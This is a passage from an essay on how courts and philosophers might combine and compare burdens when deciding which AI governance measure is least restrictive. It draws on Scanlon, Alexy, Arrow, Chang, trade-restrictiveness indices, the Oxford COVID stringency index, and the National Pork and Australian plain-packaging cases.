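The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to letting many small burdens outweigh a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject each principle that would permit it, and he allows people to object only on their own behalf, one at a time. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, during a World Cup match. Jones is in great pain, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many people are watching. Someone who added up the viewers' disappointment would have to leave Jones there if the audience were large enough.

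Used as a combining rule, Scanlon's view ranks measures by the strongest complaint that any single person has against each. Suppose a deployment restriction costs ten million users €2 each, while a pause costs the founders of fifty small AI companies €200,000 each. The pause is less restrictive by total cost, at €10 million against €20 million. But on Scanlon's view the deployment restriction is far less restrictive, because the largest loss to any one person is €2, compared with €200,000 under the pause.

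The rule applies to individual people, so a court can't apply it using only a table of burdens by group. A large developer's 10 points under the pause don't measure any one person's complaint. If the company has a million shareholders, each may lose very little, and the strongest complaint may come from an employee who loses her job. A founder who put his savings into a small company may have a stronger complaint than anyone at the large developer.

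Chance makes individual complaints harder to measure. If a pause delays a medical discovery, each of ten million people may face a one-in-a-million risk of dying because of the delay. Each person's complaint looks trivial if it is discounted by that probability, yet about ten people will die, and nobody has a stronger complaint than they do. Philosophers sympathetic to Scanlon disagree about whether to count the discounted complaints or the complaints of the people who die.

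Another difficulty is that the strongest complaint doesn't depend on how many people share it. If one measure takes a year's work from a single researcher and another takes a year's work from each of a thousand researchers, the strongest complaints are equal. Scanlon answers that numbers can break ties, because otherwise the additional people could object that their presence made no difference. But if the single researcher would lose a year and a day, there is no tie, and the measure that burdens the thousand ranks as less restrictive.

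To avoid that result, some philosophers let numbers count whenever the individual burdens are close enough in size. Alex Voorhoeve defends a rule of this kind in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). It fits many people's intuitions, but a simple version can leave a court with nothing to uphold. Say that a burden is close enough to another if it is at least half as large, and consider these measures:

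- Measure A burdens one person by 10.
- Measure B burdens five people by 6 each.
- Measure C burdens a hundred people by 3 each.

A is less restrictive than B, because 6 is close enough to 10 for the five people's burdens to be added together, and their total of 30 is more than 10. B is less restrictive than C, because 3 is close enough to 6 and 300 is more than 30. But C is less restrictive than A, because 3 is not close enough to 10, so the hundred people can't combine their complaints. Every measure therefore has a less restrictive alternative, so all three fail the necessity test. A court could avoid this cycle by letting the full list of options determine which complaints count, but then its ranking of two measures could change whenever the legislature drafted a third.

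### The importance of the right

The rules so far measure how much people lose. Courts also care about which right a measure interferes with, and most would protect political speech more firmly than the freedom to run a business. Alexy's *weight formula* combines the two considerations:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the right, and the bottom line describes the competing aim. On the top line, I is how seriously the measure interferes with the right. On the bottom line, it is how seriously the aim would be harmed if the government did not interfere. Alexy scores I as 1, 2 or 4 for light, moderate or serious. A is the importance of the right or aim in general. R is the reliability of the evidence, scored as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If W is greater than 1, the right prevails. Suppose a pause certainly and seriously interferes with a right to avert a serious danger that is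 only plausible. If the right and the aim are equally important in general, W is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the pause is disproportionate.

Pirker's *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review* (2013) discusses Alexy's formula under proportionality in the strict sense, the balancing step. A court that used the formula to find the least restrictive measure would therefore bring balancing into the necessity test. The court could still add up burdens on different rights this way, because Alexy extends the formula to several rights on one side by summing their products. Equally effective measures have the same aim, so only the numerator, the sum for the burdened rights, would matter.

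Suppose the court calls burdens of up to 3 light, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more serious. If all the rights are equally important and the evidence equally good, licensing scores 2 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 9, the deployment restriction also scores 9, and the pause scores 8. If researchers' freedom to study and publish counts double, licensing scores 13, the deployment restriction 11, and the pause 9. The pause scores lowest partly because the grades are coarse. The developers' burden of 10 under the pause and the users' burden of 7 under the deployment restriction both count as "serious".

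Petersen's objection that Alexy's numbers are arbitrary does not affect the first of these results. Licensing and the deployment restriction each impose one light, two moderate and one serious burden, while the pause imposes two light, one moderate and one serious. Any numbers that rise with seriousness would therefore rank the pause as the least restrictive.

That stops being true once the court considers how reliable the evidence is. Developers' burdens are usually the best documented. If the evidence for them is certain and the evidence for everyone else's is only plausible, the scores become 5.5 for licensing, 5 for the deployment restriction and 6 for the pause, which falls from first place to last. If the court used Petersen's 1, 10 and 15 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the deployment restriction would still lead, but the pause would overtake licensing.

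Alexy has a good reason to consider reliability, since a government should not severely restrict people based on a guess. Discounting people's burdens is harder to justify. If researchers can't prove exactly how much people will lose, the true loss may as easily be higher than the estimate as lower, and halving the estimate favours whoever can afford to document their losses. A discount would make sense only if the loss might not happen at all.

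Alexy can answer complaints about the numbers by saying that the formula shows which judgments a court has to defend, but the court must still make them. That is a reasonable defence of the formula as a checklist, but it doesn't help a court that wants the arithmetic to produce the ranking.

### What each rule requires a court to compare

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen distinguished several kinds of comparison between persons. The combining rules need different ones.

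| Rule | What the court must compare between parties |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Nothing |
| Total burden | Differences: whether one party's extra loss is larger than another's saving |
| Worst-hit party or strongest complaint | Levels: which of two burdens is heavier |
| Total of the squared burdens | Levels and differences |
| Weight formula | Graded burdens on one scale, plus the importance of each right |

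A court that adds up burdens can compare the pause with licensing without knowing which party is worst hit. It needs to know that replacing the pause with licensing would raise the combined burden on researchers and foreign actors by 9 points and lower the combined burden on developers and users by 7. If the court had overestimated the developers' burden by 4 points under every measure, correcting the error would lower every total by 4 and leave their order unchanged. But it would also lower the largest burden under the pause from 10 to 6, making the pause the least restrictive measure when measures are ranked by the burden on the worst-hit party.

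To rank measures by the burden on the worst-hit party, the court only has to put the burdens in order. If the developers' burden of 10 is the largest of all, scoring it as 10,000 would not change the ranking.

Both kinds of comparison are contestable, so a court might prefer to ask each party for nothing more than a ranking. Leave foreign actors out for a moment. From mildest to harshest, the other three parties rank the measures as follows:

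- Developers: deployment restriction, licensing, pause.
- Researchers: pause, deployment restriction, licensing.
- Users: licensing, pause, deployment restriction.

Two of the three parties find the deployment restriction milder than licensing, two find licensing milder than the pause, and two find the pause milder than the deployment restriction. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century. If a majority decides which measures are less restrictive, every measure again has a less restrictive alternative. Adding foreign actors breaks this cycle but leaves licensing tied with both other measures.

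Another method ranks the measures for each party from lightest burden to heaviest, gives no points for first place, one for second and two for third, and treats the measure with the lowest total as the least restrictive. With all four parties, the pause scores 3, licensing 4 and the deployment restriction 5. If the government then drafts a stricter licence with the profile (8, 9, 3, 5), which is worse for every party than the original, licensing still scores 4 but the pause rises to 5, so they swap places. A government could therefore make its licence look less restrictive than a pause by also proposing a stricter licence that it never intended to pass.

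Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer method would avoid all such problems. He considered rules that turn the parties' rankings into one complete and transitive ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for any rankings the parties might have.
- If every party finds one measure milder than another, the combined ranking agrees.
- The combined ranking of two measures depends only on how the parties rank those two.
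- No single party's ranking always prevails.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are at least two parties and three measures. Majority voting can fail to give a transitive ranking, and the points method breaks the third condition. That condition is especially important for the necessity test, because whether a licence restricts people less than a pause shouldn't depend on which other measures the government has drafted.

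Arrow's result is less of an obstacle when the measures differ only in amount. Suppose the options are reviews of thirty, sixty and ninety days. If each party has a preferred length and dislikes moving away from it in either direction, majority voting among an odd number of parties produces no cycles. There is little reason to expect preferences to follow this pattern when the measures are as different as a licence and a pause.

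Sen showed that asking the parties how *strongly* they feel doesn't help either, unless the court can compare one party's answers with another's. If a developer says the pause is twice as bad as licensing, the court still can't weigh that difference against a user's. Collecting more information lets the court escape Arrow's theorem only if it can compare burdens across parties.

### Rough comparisons

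Burdens on different parties can be compared roughly. In Sen's example, nobody can measure exactly how much pleasure Nero took in the burning of Rome or how much the other Romans suffered, but hardly anyone doubts that the suffering was greater. Sen proposed using a range of possible weights and accepting a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

The government testing service described earlier, with the profile (0, 3, 5, 1), shows how useful this can be. Compared with the pause, it places ten fewer points on developers and one more on researchers, so its total is lower unless a researcher's point is worth at least ten of a developer's. Compared with licensing, it places three more points on users and fourteen fewer on everyone else, so its total is lower unless a user's point is worth more than about four and two-thirds of anyone else's. It dominates the deployment restriction. A court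 that is confident only that no party's point is worth more than four of another's can still conclude that the testing service is the least restrictive of the four measures.

The same method leaves the original three measures unranked even if the court narrows the range to a factor of two. That seems right, because their totals of 18, 20 and 21 are too close to rank using invented or estimated scores. This approach is better than choosing a single set of weights, because a judge only has to defend a limit on how much the weights differ. Like the total-burden rule, it assumes that losses to different people can be added together.

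### Two indices of trade restrictions

Economists who compare countries' trade policies have to turn thousands of tariffs into one number. If they average the tariffs, weighting each by how much of that good the country imports, a tariff on shoes high enough to stop all shoe imports gets a weight of zero and doesn't raise the average.

In *The Mercantilist Index of Trade Policy*, Anderson and Neary (2003) combine a country's tariffs and quotas into one number, the uniform tariff that would keep the total volume of imports the same. Their earlier trade restrictiveness index uses the uniform tariff that would keep the real income of the country's residents the same. The import-based index suits trade negotiations because foreign exporters care about how much they can sell, not about their customers' welfare.

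The two indices can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In Anderson and Neary's sample of 25 countries, Morocco's restrictions in 1984 were equivalent to a uniform tariff of 18.5 per cent in their effect on Moroccan welfare, but only 9.7 per cent in their effect on imports. For Peru in 1991, the equivalent tariffs were 16.0 per cent for welfare and 15.8 per cent for imports. Morocco was therefore more restrictive than Peru towards its own residents but less restrictive towards foreign sellers.

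The difference arises because Peru's tariffs were nearly uniform and Morocco's varied widely. In a simple model, a tariff reduces imports in proportion to its rate, but the welfare loss to residents grows with the square of the rate. Suppose a country imports two similar goods and puts a 20 per cent tariff on one and none on the other. Imports fall as much as they would under a 10 per cent tariff on both. The welfare loss is the same as under a tariff of √((20² + 0²)/2), or about 14.1 per cent, on both. A second country with a 12 per cent tariff on both goods is therefore more restrictive than the first when measured by imports, but less restrictive when measured by welfare.

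Each index yields one clear ranking because it covers one kind of effect. The welfare index models all residents as a single representative consumer, so a tariff's separate effects on farmers and shoppers appear only as a net figure. Anderson and Neary also considered measuring the effect on foreigners' real income, but rejected that approach for a world of many countries because it would require a separate index for each trading partner. Measuring import volume avoids this problem because it treats all partners alike.

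A similar index for AI could list, for each measure, the length of pause that would burden a given party equally. Developers might equate a licence with a three-month pause. Researchers, who hardly mind a pause, might say five years. Months of pause would be a convenient unit for each party, but a month would be a much larger loss for developers than for researchers, so the court couldn't add the figures together.

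### The Oxford stringency index

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team at Oxford University scored how strictly governments restricted daily life. The final version of its data, which Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, describe, covers 185 countries for every day from 2020 to 2022. The stringency index combines nine indicators, eight for closures and limits on movement and one for public information campaigns. Each indicator gets a score from 0 to 100:

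score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the level of the policy and N is the highest level on that indicator's scale. F is 1 if the indicator distinguishes local policies from general ones, and f is 1 if the policy is general. A local policy therefore loses half a level. If there is no policy, the score is 0. The index is the average of the nine scores.

For example, closing some levels of schooling nationwide is level 2 out of 3 and scores 66.7. International travel restrictions at level 3 out of 4 score 75. In Hale and colleagues' worked example, these two scores and seven others average 43.98.

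The average gives every indicator the same weight, so a nationwide information campaign at the highest level adds 11.1 points to the index, as much as closing every school in the country, although the campaign restricts nobody. Within each indicator, a step from level 1 to level 2 counts as much as a step from 2 to 3. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, an earlier account of the data by Hale, Angrist and colleagues, doesn't claim that these steps are equal in size and calls equal weighting a "strong assumption". They checked the index against a statistical model that didn't rely on that assumption, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. This supports the index as a summary of government activity, but it can't show that people found the policies equally burdensome, because neither set of scores includes what anyone lost.

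The levels can also hide differences that matter to the people affected. In spring 2020, stay-at-home orders in France and the United Kingdom were at the same level, but only French residents had to complete a form before leaving home.

The formula barely accounts for who is restricted. A local policy loses half a level whether it covers one town or half the country. If a country has both local and general rules, the coders record the stricter one. Confining one city at level 3 therefore scores 83.3 for that indicator, while confining the whole population at level 2 scores 66.7. School closures burden children and their parents, and workplace closures burden people who can't work from home, but the index has no separate entries for these groups.

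Vaccine passes eventually led the team to calculate the index separately for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In France, people needed a pass to enter cinemas, theatres and bars or to travel between regions. At one point the French index was 51.85 points higher for unvaccinated people, the widest gap in Europe. Across the 140 countries with separate rules, the gap averaged only 6.92 points in 2022.

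Hale and colleagues publish separate scores for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, a simple average of the two, and an average weighted by the share of people vaccinated. The weighted average can fall as more people are vaccinated, even if the rules stay the same. Suppose vaccinated people score 20 and unvaccinated people 71.85, a gap as wide as the French one. The weighted average is 30.4 when 80 per cent of the population is vaccinated and 25.2 when 90 per cent is. Only the separate score for unvaccinated people shows that they face the same restrictions as before.

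## Burdens that share no common measure

A court has to put different parties' losses on one scale to add them up, or even to find the heaviest one. That is hard when the losses differ in kind. A licence may take away a researcher's freedom to publish a model, while an identity check reduces a user's privacy, and nobody has a unit that measures both. Some legal scholars conclude that courts can't rationally say which of the two restricts people more.

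### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two burdens are *incommensurable* if they cannot be measured in a common unit. Two governance measures are *incomparable* in restrictiveness if neither is more restrictive than the other and they are not equally restrictive. Legal writers often use "incommensurable" for both. In *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, Ríos Carrillo (2024) considers this misleading.

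A court can compare burdens even when they have no common unit. For example, a ten-year ban on publishing any model is more restrictive than requiring users to tick a box confirming they are adults, although the ban limits publishing and the tick box affects privacy.

Even a common unit does not always settle a comparison. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality: Challenging the critics*, considers a state that kills one person and uses his organs to save five others. There are lives on both sides, but almost everyone thinks counting them gives the wrong answer.

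A comparison needs a criterion that applies to both things compared. Nobody can rank Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against the *Mona Lisa* for musical beauty, because a painting has none. Grégoire Webber, a critic of proportionality, complains that judges rarely identify the criterion by which they compare two principles. Alexy's answer is "constitutional importance", though Ríos Carrillo admits that this phrase may just stand for whatever matters. The necessity test uses restrictiveness, which applies to both the licence and the identity check. But restrictiveness may not be a single criterion either, since two measures can rank differently on severity, duration and the other dimensions even when they burden the same developer.

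### The small-improvement argument

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both argued that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better than the other. Their *small-improvement argument* also works for restrictiveness. Suppose a legislature is choosing between two equally effective measures. The first is a licence, costing researchers €500 a year, that lets them study powerful models and offer them as a hosted service but not publish the weights. The second is a system of identity checks that lets researchers publish the weights but requires everyone who uses or downloads a powerful model to prove who they are.

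1. The licence is neither more nor less restrictive than the identity checks.
2. The licence without the fee is less restrictive than the licence with the fee.
3. The licence without the fee is still not less restrictive than the identity checks.

If the original licence and the checks were equally restrictive, anything less restrictive than the original licence would also be less restrictive than the checks. The free licence is less restrictive than the original (premise 2), so it would also be less restrictive than the checks, which contradicts premise 3. The original licence and the checks are therefore not equally restrictive, and neither is less restrictive than the other (premise 1).

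By contrast, when two measures differ only in cost, even a small reduction breaks a tie between them. If each costs developers €1 million a year and the government takes €500 off one, that one is now cheaper.

Premise 2 is the safest of the three, because the free licence dominates the original as long as nobody else has to make up the missing fee. The other two premises rest on people's judgement, and they are plausible only because the improvement is small. If the licence also let researchers publish their weights after thirty days, many people would call it less restrictive than the checks.

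Dominance also leaves some pairs of measures unranked, but only because a court relying on it does not compare one party's losses with another's. The small-improvement argument is more troubling because it suggests that some pairs would stay unranked even if a court tried to make that comparison.

### Four explanations

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, which he called "incommensurable". Francisco Urbina, whose critique of proportionality Ríos Carrillo discusses, takes a similar view of conflicts between constitutional principles. He thinks a gain in one kind of value can't replace a loss in another, just as "a house does not become pretty by being very big". If he is right, the licence restricts publishing and the checks restrict privacy, but there is no fact about which restricts people more.

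Chang disagrees. Her *chaining argument* starts with a check that only asks users to tick a box, which is clearly less restrictive than the licence. The check then becomes stricter in tiny steps, asking users for an email address, then a phone number, then a name, and eventually a passport. Chang holds that no tiny step could turn two comparable measures into incomparable ones, so the full identity checks must still be comparable with the licence. Since they are neither more restrictive, nor less, nor equally so, she concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls *parity*. Two measures on a par differ in restrictiveness, but neither is more restrictive than the other.

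Parity is different from rough equality. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but parity doesn't always carry over in this way. The original licence could be on a par with the checks, and the checks with the free licence, even though the free licence is plainly less restrictive than the original.

The chaining argument has a weakness. Somewhere along the chain, the checks stop being less restrictive than the licence, although no single step looks big enough to make the difference. If a tiny step can stop the checks from being less restrictive, Chang needs to explain why a tiny step can't also make the checks and the licence incomparable.

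John Broome, a philosopher and economist, attributes the problem to vagueness. "Less restrictive", like "bald", has no sharp boundary, so for some pairs it is neither true nor false that one measure is less restrictive. Broome also argues that this vagueness rules out incomparability. At the point in the chain where a check stops being clearly less restrictive than the licence, it is unclear whether the check is less restrictive, but clearly false that the licence is less restrictive than the check. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make the check less restrictive. Truly incomparable measures could therefore exist only if the boundary around them were perfectly sharp, which is hard to believe of a word like "restrictive". Other philosophers deny that the asymmetry settles the ranking.

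The remaining possibility is that one measure is less restrictive and nobody knows which. Chang answers with an example about taste. Someone who has just tried a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant coffee wouldn't taste better than the tea either. It is hard to identify any fact about the tastes that this person is missing.

Legislators know much less about the effects of AI measures than people know about their own tastes. They can't tell how many patients would stop asking a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms if it had their names, or how much research depends on published weights. If legislators can't rank the two measures, ignorance is therefore the first explanation to rule out, and a trial period might teach them enough to do so.

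| Explanation | Is the licence less restrictive than the checks? | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No, nor the reverse | Nothing about restrictiveness |
| Parity | No, nor the reverse | Nothing about how much each restricts |
| Vagueness | Neither true nor false | A decision about where to draw the line |
| Ignorance | Yes or no, but nobody knows | Better evidence |

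For the necessity test, it makes no difference whether two measures are incomparable or on a par, because in both cases neither is less restrictive than the other. If the measures cannot be ranked because of vagueness or ignorance, the side with the burden of proof loses, since challengers cannot show that the checks are less restrictive than the licence and the government cannot show that they are not.

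### *Bendix* and *National Pork*

American judges have argued about a similar problem in interstate commerce cases. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. The court also considers whether the state could have served its interest as well with less effect on commerce, which is close to the necessity test.

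In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988), the Supreme Court reviewed an Ohio law that suspended the time limit on lawsuits against out-of-state companies. A company could avoid this only by appointing an agent in Ohio, which exposed it to lawsuits there on any subject. The majority weighed the burden against Ohio's interests and struck the law down. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result because the law discriminated against out-of-state companies, but he objected to the weighing. He compared it to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

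Scalia's comparison to length and weight exaggerates the difficulty. Length and weight share no basis for comparison, but a company's legal exposure and a resident's chance to sue it both matter to the people concerned. Scalia was right that these two have no common unit, but that doesn't mean nobody can compare them.

The justices returned to the question in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Most of the farmers who would have to rebuild their barns were in other states. Two industry groups sued, and the Court had to decide whether their claim could go forward under *Pike*.

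| Justices | Can courts weigh these burdens and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden on commerce? | Should the claim go forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges have no neutral rule for weighing farmers' costs against voters' moral concern for animals, and that such choices belong to the voters. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that courts sometimes have to weigh values that seem incommensurable. He cited a 1939 case in which the Court weighed clean streets against the freedom to hand out leaflets.

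Six justices thought courts could do the weighing, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost five to four, because only four justices believed both. With six justices against it, Scalia's objection has not become law. But those six gave little guidance on how to weigh, since four would have left that to the lower court and the other two never reached it. A state AI law whose costs fell mainly on developers elsewhere could raise the same question.

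### Whether balancing is rational

Most academic writing on balancing is about rights, as Jordan (2024) notes, but the dispute is much the same. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, calls proportionality "a misguided quest for precision and objectivity" in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). In a later essay, *Total Freedom*, he complains that judges no longer ask what is right or wrong, only whether something is "appropriate, adequate, intensive, or far reaching". In his view, talk of weights hides a moral choice that judges should make openly.

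Möller replies that balancing can simply be moral argument. In *Hatton*, residents near Heathrow airport complained about night flights. One panel of the European Court of Human Rights sided with them, but a larger one later sided with the British government. Möller thinks a calculation of costs and benefits would have made the case easy, because the flights were worth so much more than the sleep of a fairly small number of people who could move. The judges must therefore have been asking how much noise a state may fairly impose on people for economic gain.

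He gives no figures, and an economist might want to count the residents' lost sleep before calling the case easy. But his main point, that someone can weigh considerations by giving reasons without measuring anything, doesn't depend on *Hatton*. It answers the objection that balancing needs a common unit, but it also concedes much of what Tsakyrakis wants. A judge who ranks identity checks below a licence would have to explain why the loss of privacy is the lesser restriction, and couldn't rely on a table of scores.

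The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott accepts that judges can balance competing interests in clear cases. In *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), he applies the idea of vagueness to the British case of *Quila*. To deter forced marriages, the government refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21, which also kept apart young couples who had married freely. According to Ríos Carrillo, Endicott thinks the rule would clearly be disproportionate if it hardly reduced forced marriages, and clearly proportionate if it greatly reduced them and hardly affected willing couples. Between these extremes, a judge might know every relevant fact and still have no conclusive reason to prefer either interest. Endicott defends judges' power to decide even these cases, because the legal system needs somebody to do so.

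Ríos Carrillo objects that this answers a different question. If a judge picks a winner because somebody has to, it is still open which interest mattered more. The state could just as well tell the parties to negotiate, or compensate both. He adds that judges don't defend their rulings by saying the case was too vague to resolve, which he takes as a reason to prefer parity. That is weak evidence, since judges have a strong incentive to sound more certain than they are.

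Virgílio Afonso da Silva, in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011), defends balancing by comparing principles in particular cases rather than in the abstract. Nobody can say whether freedom or health matters more in general, but a judge can compare a slight loss of one with a large gain in the other. He accepts that two principles may be on a par, but thinks this happens only when the interferences are equally serious. Cristóbal Caviedes replies that the quality of an interference matters as well as its size. A tiny inheritance tax takes little money, but some people may find it insulting. An identity check takes two minutes, but a political exile may object strongly to any record of who asked what.

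#### Comparing each value with its own minimum

Another response is to measure each value only against itself. Veel's *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making* (2010) adapts a method that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargainers whose gains have no common unit. The court sets a minimum level for each value. For each measure, it then works out how far above its minimum each value would be and multiplies the results.

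Suppose the licence leaves researchers' freedom 3 points above its minimum and users' privacy 8 points above its minimum, while the identity checks leave freedom 6 points above and privacy 5. Multiplying the points gives the licence a score of 3 × 8 = 24 and the checks a score of 6 × 5 = 30, so the checks are preferable. If the court measured researchers' freedom in units a hundred times smaller, both scores would be a hundred times larger and their order would stay the same. The court therefore needs no exchange rate between freedom and privacy to use this method.

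In *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013), Petersen objects that the method assumes both values have equal weight. He also doubts that judges could measure even one value precisely enough, for example by deciding whether an insulting film reduces religious freedom by 30, 40 or 50 per cent. The result would also reverse if the court set the minimum for privacy 4 points higher, because the licence would then score 3 × 4 = 12 and the checks 6 × 1 = 6.

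#### Leaving the choice to legislators

Petersen defends balancing on the ground that courts have no good substitute for it. Legislators also compare incommensurable values, for example when they permit wiretaps to fight crime, but voters can remove those who choose badly. Critics of balancing conclude that judges should leave such choices to legislators. Petersen replies that legislatures tend to neglect minorities and listen to well-organised lobbies, so courts need some way to check their decisions. AI fits this pattern fairly well, since a large developer can pay lobbyists, unlike most scattered groups of volunteers.

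Barclay (2025) would reduce the need for balancing by treating rights as *exclusionary reasons*, which rule out certain grounds for action. A court could then strike down a licence without balancing if officials designed it to silence critics. But the approach wouldn't help the court choose between a licence and identity checks if the government adopted each for safety alone.

### Value judgements in the necessity test

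The German scholar Bernhard Schlink proposed that courts stop after the necessity test. A judge would then never have to weigh a right against a public aim. The proposal is attractive because it seems to replace a moral question with a factual one.

Petersen doubts that it does. In the Canadian case *RJR-MacDonald*, judges disagreed about whether a partial ban on tobacco advertising would have worked as well as the total ban. The evidence couldn't settle the question, so they had to decide who should bear the risk of a mistake. The majority put that risk on the government and struck down the total ban. A court that stops at the necessity test can also let harsh measures through. A German case concerned an extremely painful examination of a suspect's brain in a prosecution for a minor offence. Even if no milder examination would have worked, this one was plainly out of proportion. Schlink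 would reject it by denying that the aim was legitimate, but that only moves the balancing to an earlier step.

Petersen's most important point for AI measures is that when an alternative interferes with somebody else's rights, the comparison needs "a second currency", and incommensurable values enter the necessity test itself. Replacing the licence with identity checks is one such alternative, because it restricts users' privacy instead of researchers' freedom to publish.

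Bilchitz argues that the test involves value judgements even when only one right is at stake. Some restrictions affect the core of a right and others only its margins, so a judge can't say how serious a restriction is without deciding what the right is for. If freedom to publish weights exists to spread knowledge, a licence that allows detailed papers and a hosted service leaves much of that freedom intact. If it exists to let people work without depending on a company, the same licence removes most of it. Measuring how many models researchers would publish can't settle which purpose is the right one.

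In *Williams*, the feasible alternatives depended on staff and buildings, but they can also depend on politics. A government might reject a milder measure because it would provoke mass protests. Bilchitz warns that if a court accepted this excuse too readily, it would let an angry majority decide how far a minority's rights extend.

He seems right that the necessity test is not purely factual. But Schlink's version still has an advantage, because comparing two restrictions on one person's freedom to publish is a much narrower task for a judge than comparing that freedom with public safety. Much of this advantage disappears when the alternatives burden different people.

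### Choosing between unranked measures

If the licence and the identity checks are incomparable or on a par, a legislature can reasonably choose either, and a preference for the other measure does not show that the choice was a mistake. Möller draws the same conclusion about values he calls *strongly incommensurable*, meaning that reason cannot settle the choice between them. Since the legislature has done nothing wrong by choosing one, a court in a democracy should let the choice stand. This is a problem for critics who hoped to protect rights by attacking balancing, because the more often values are strongly incommensurable, the fewer laws judges may strike down.

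Legislators still can't do whatever they like. In the example, the licence with the fee fails the necessity test because the free licence is equally effective and burdens researchers less, even though neither licence can be ranked against the identity checks. Webber accepts this, although he thinks that whenever several criteria are involved, reason can't determine the choice. Möller quotes him as saying that a scheme with all the benefits of another and less interference is the one to choose.

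A court can still reject an undominated measure that is far more restrictive than an alternative, as the pause was compared with the government testing service. Möller points out that nearly all policy decisions involve several criteria, so if several criteria always made a choice arbitrary, reason could guide almost none of them.

A legislature can also reach an unjustified measure through a series of choices that each look reasonable. Suppose it replaces the free licence with identity checks, which are no more restrictive, and later replaces the checks with the €500 licence, which is no more restrictive than the checks. Researchers end up paying €500 for a permission they once had free, and nobody else is better off than under the first law. A court can catch this only if it compares the new measure with every available alternative, including repealed laws.

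## Whose burdens courts count

Most courts avoid the difficulty of combining burdens because they consider only some of them. A judge hears one claimant, or applies a treaty that concerns one kind of loss, and ranks the measures by that burden alone. This usually produces a single ranking, but another court may reach a different one.

The table shows how the three equally effective measures from the earlier example rank, with the burden of each in brackets.

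| Burdens the court counts | Mildest | Middle | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaining developer's | Deployment restriction (3) | Licensing (6) | Pause (10) |
| An open-source researcher's | Pause (2) | Deployment restriction (5) | Licensing (8) |
| A user's | Licensing (2) | Pause (5) | Deployment restriction (7) |
| A foreign actor's | Pause (1) | Licensing (4) | Deployment restriction (6) |
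| All four, added up | Pause (18) | Licensing (20) | Deployment restriction (21) |
| All except foreign actors', added up | Deployment restriction (15) | Licensing (16) | Pause (17) |

The last two rows are in opposite orders. The pause burdens the three domestic parties two points more in total than the deployment restriction does, but it burdens foreign actors five points less. Which measure is the least restrictive therefore depends on whether a court counts burdens on foreigners.

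### Restrictions on trade

The necessity test in the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids a government's product rules from restricting trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective.

The test came up in a dispute over cigarettes. In December 2012, Australia began requiring companies to sell them in drab brown packs, with large health warnings and the brand name in standard lettering. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO. A panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020.

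The complaining countries argued that plain packs restricted trade by stopping companies from setting their brands apart. The panel held that losing this opportunity does not necessarily limit international trade, and the Appellate Body agreed, according to a summary published by WITA, a trade association in Washington. The panel still found that plain packs restricted trade, because they helped to reduce smoking and Australia imports nearly all its tobacco, so less smoking meant fewer imports.

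That way of measuring restrictiveness made it very hard for any alternative to succeed. The complaining countries proposed four, including, by FDA's account of the ruling, higher tobacco taxes and a minimum purchase age of 21 instead of 18. A tax that reduced smoking as much as plain packs did would reduce imports as much too, so it could restrict trade less only by being less effective.

The complaining countries tried to break the tie by comparing the value of imports as well as the quantity. They argued that smokers who could no longer see premium branding would switch to cheaper cigarettes. Suppose Australia imports 1,000 packs, half at $6 and half at $4, for a total of $5,000. A measure that cuts imports of both kinds by 5 per cent reduces the total to $4,750. If plain packaging also moved 100 of the remaining purchases from $6 packs to $4 packs, the total would fall to $4,550. Judged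 by value, a tax that cut smoking equally without causing this switch would be less trade-restrictive.

The argument was sound in principle, but the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the complaining countries had not shown that such switching would necessarily reduce the value of imports. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2018), an anti-smoking group, notes in its summary of the panel report that cigarette prices in Australia rose after the change.

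The panel had also found that neither the higher age nor the higher tax would contribute as much to Australia's objective. The Appellate Body held that the panel was wrong, because an alternative can achieve the same reduction by different means. But the complaining countries needed to win on both points, and they had not shown that either alternative would restrict trade less.

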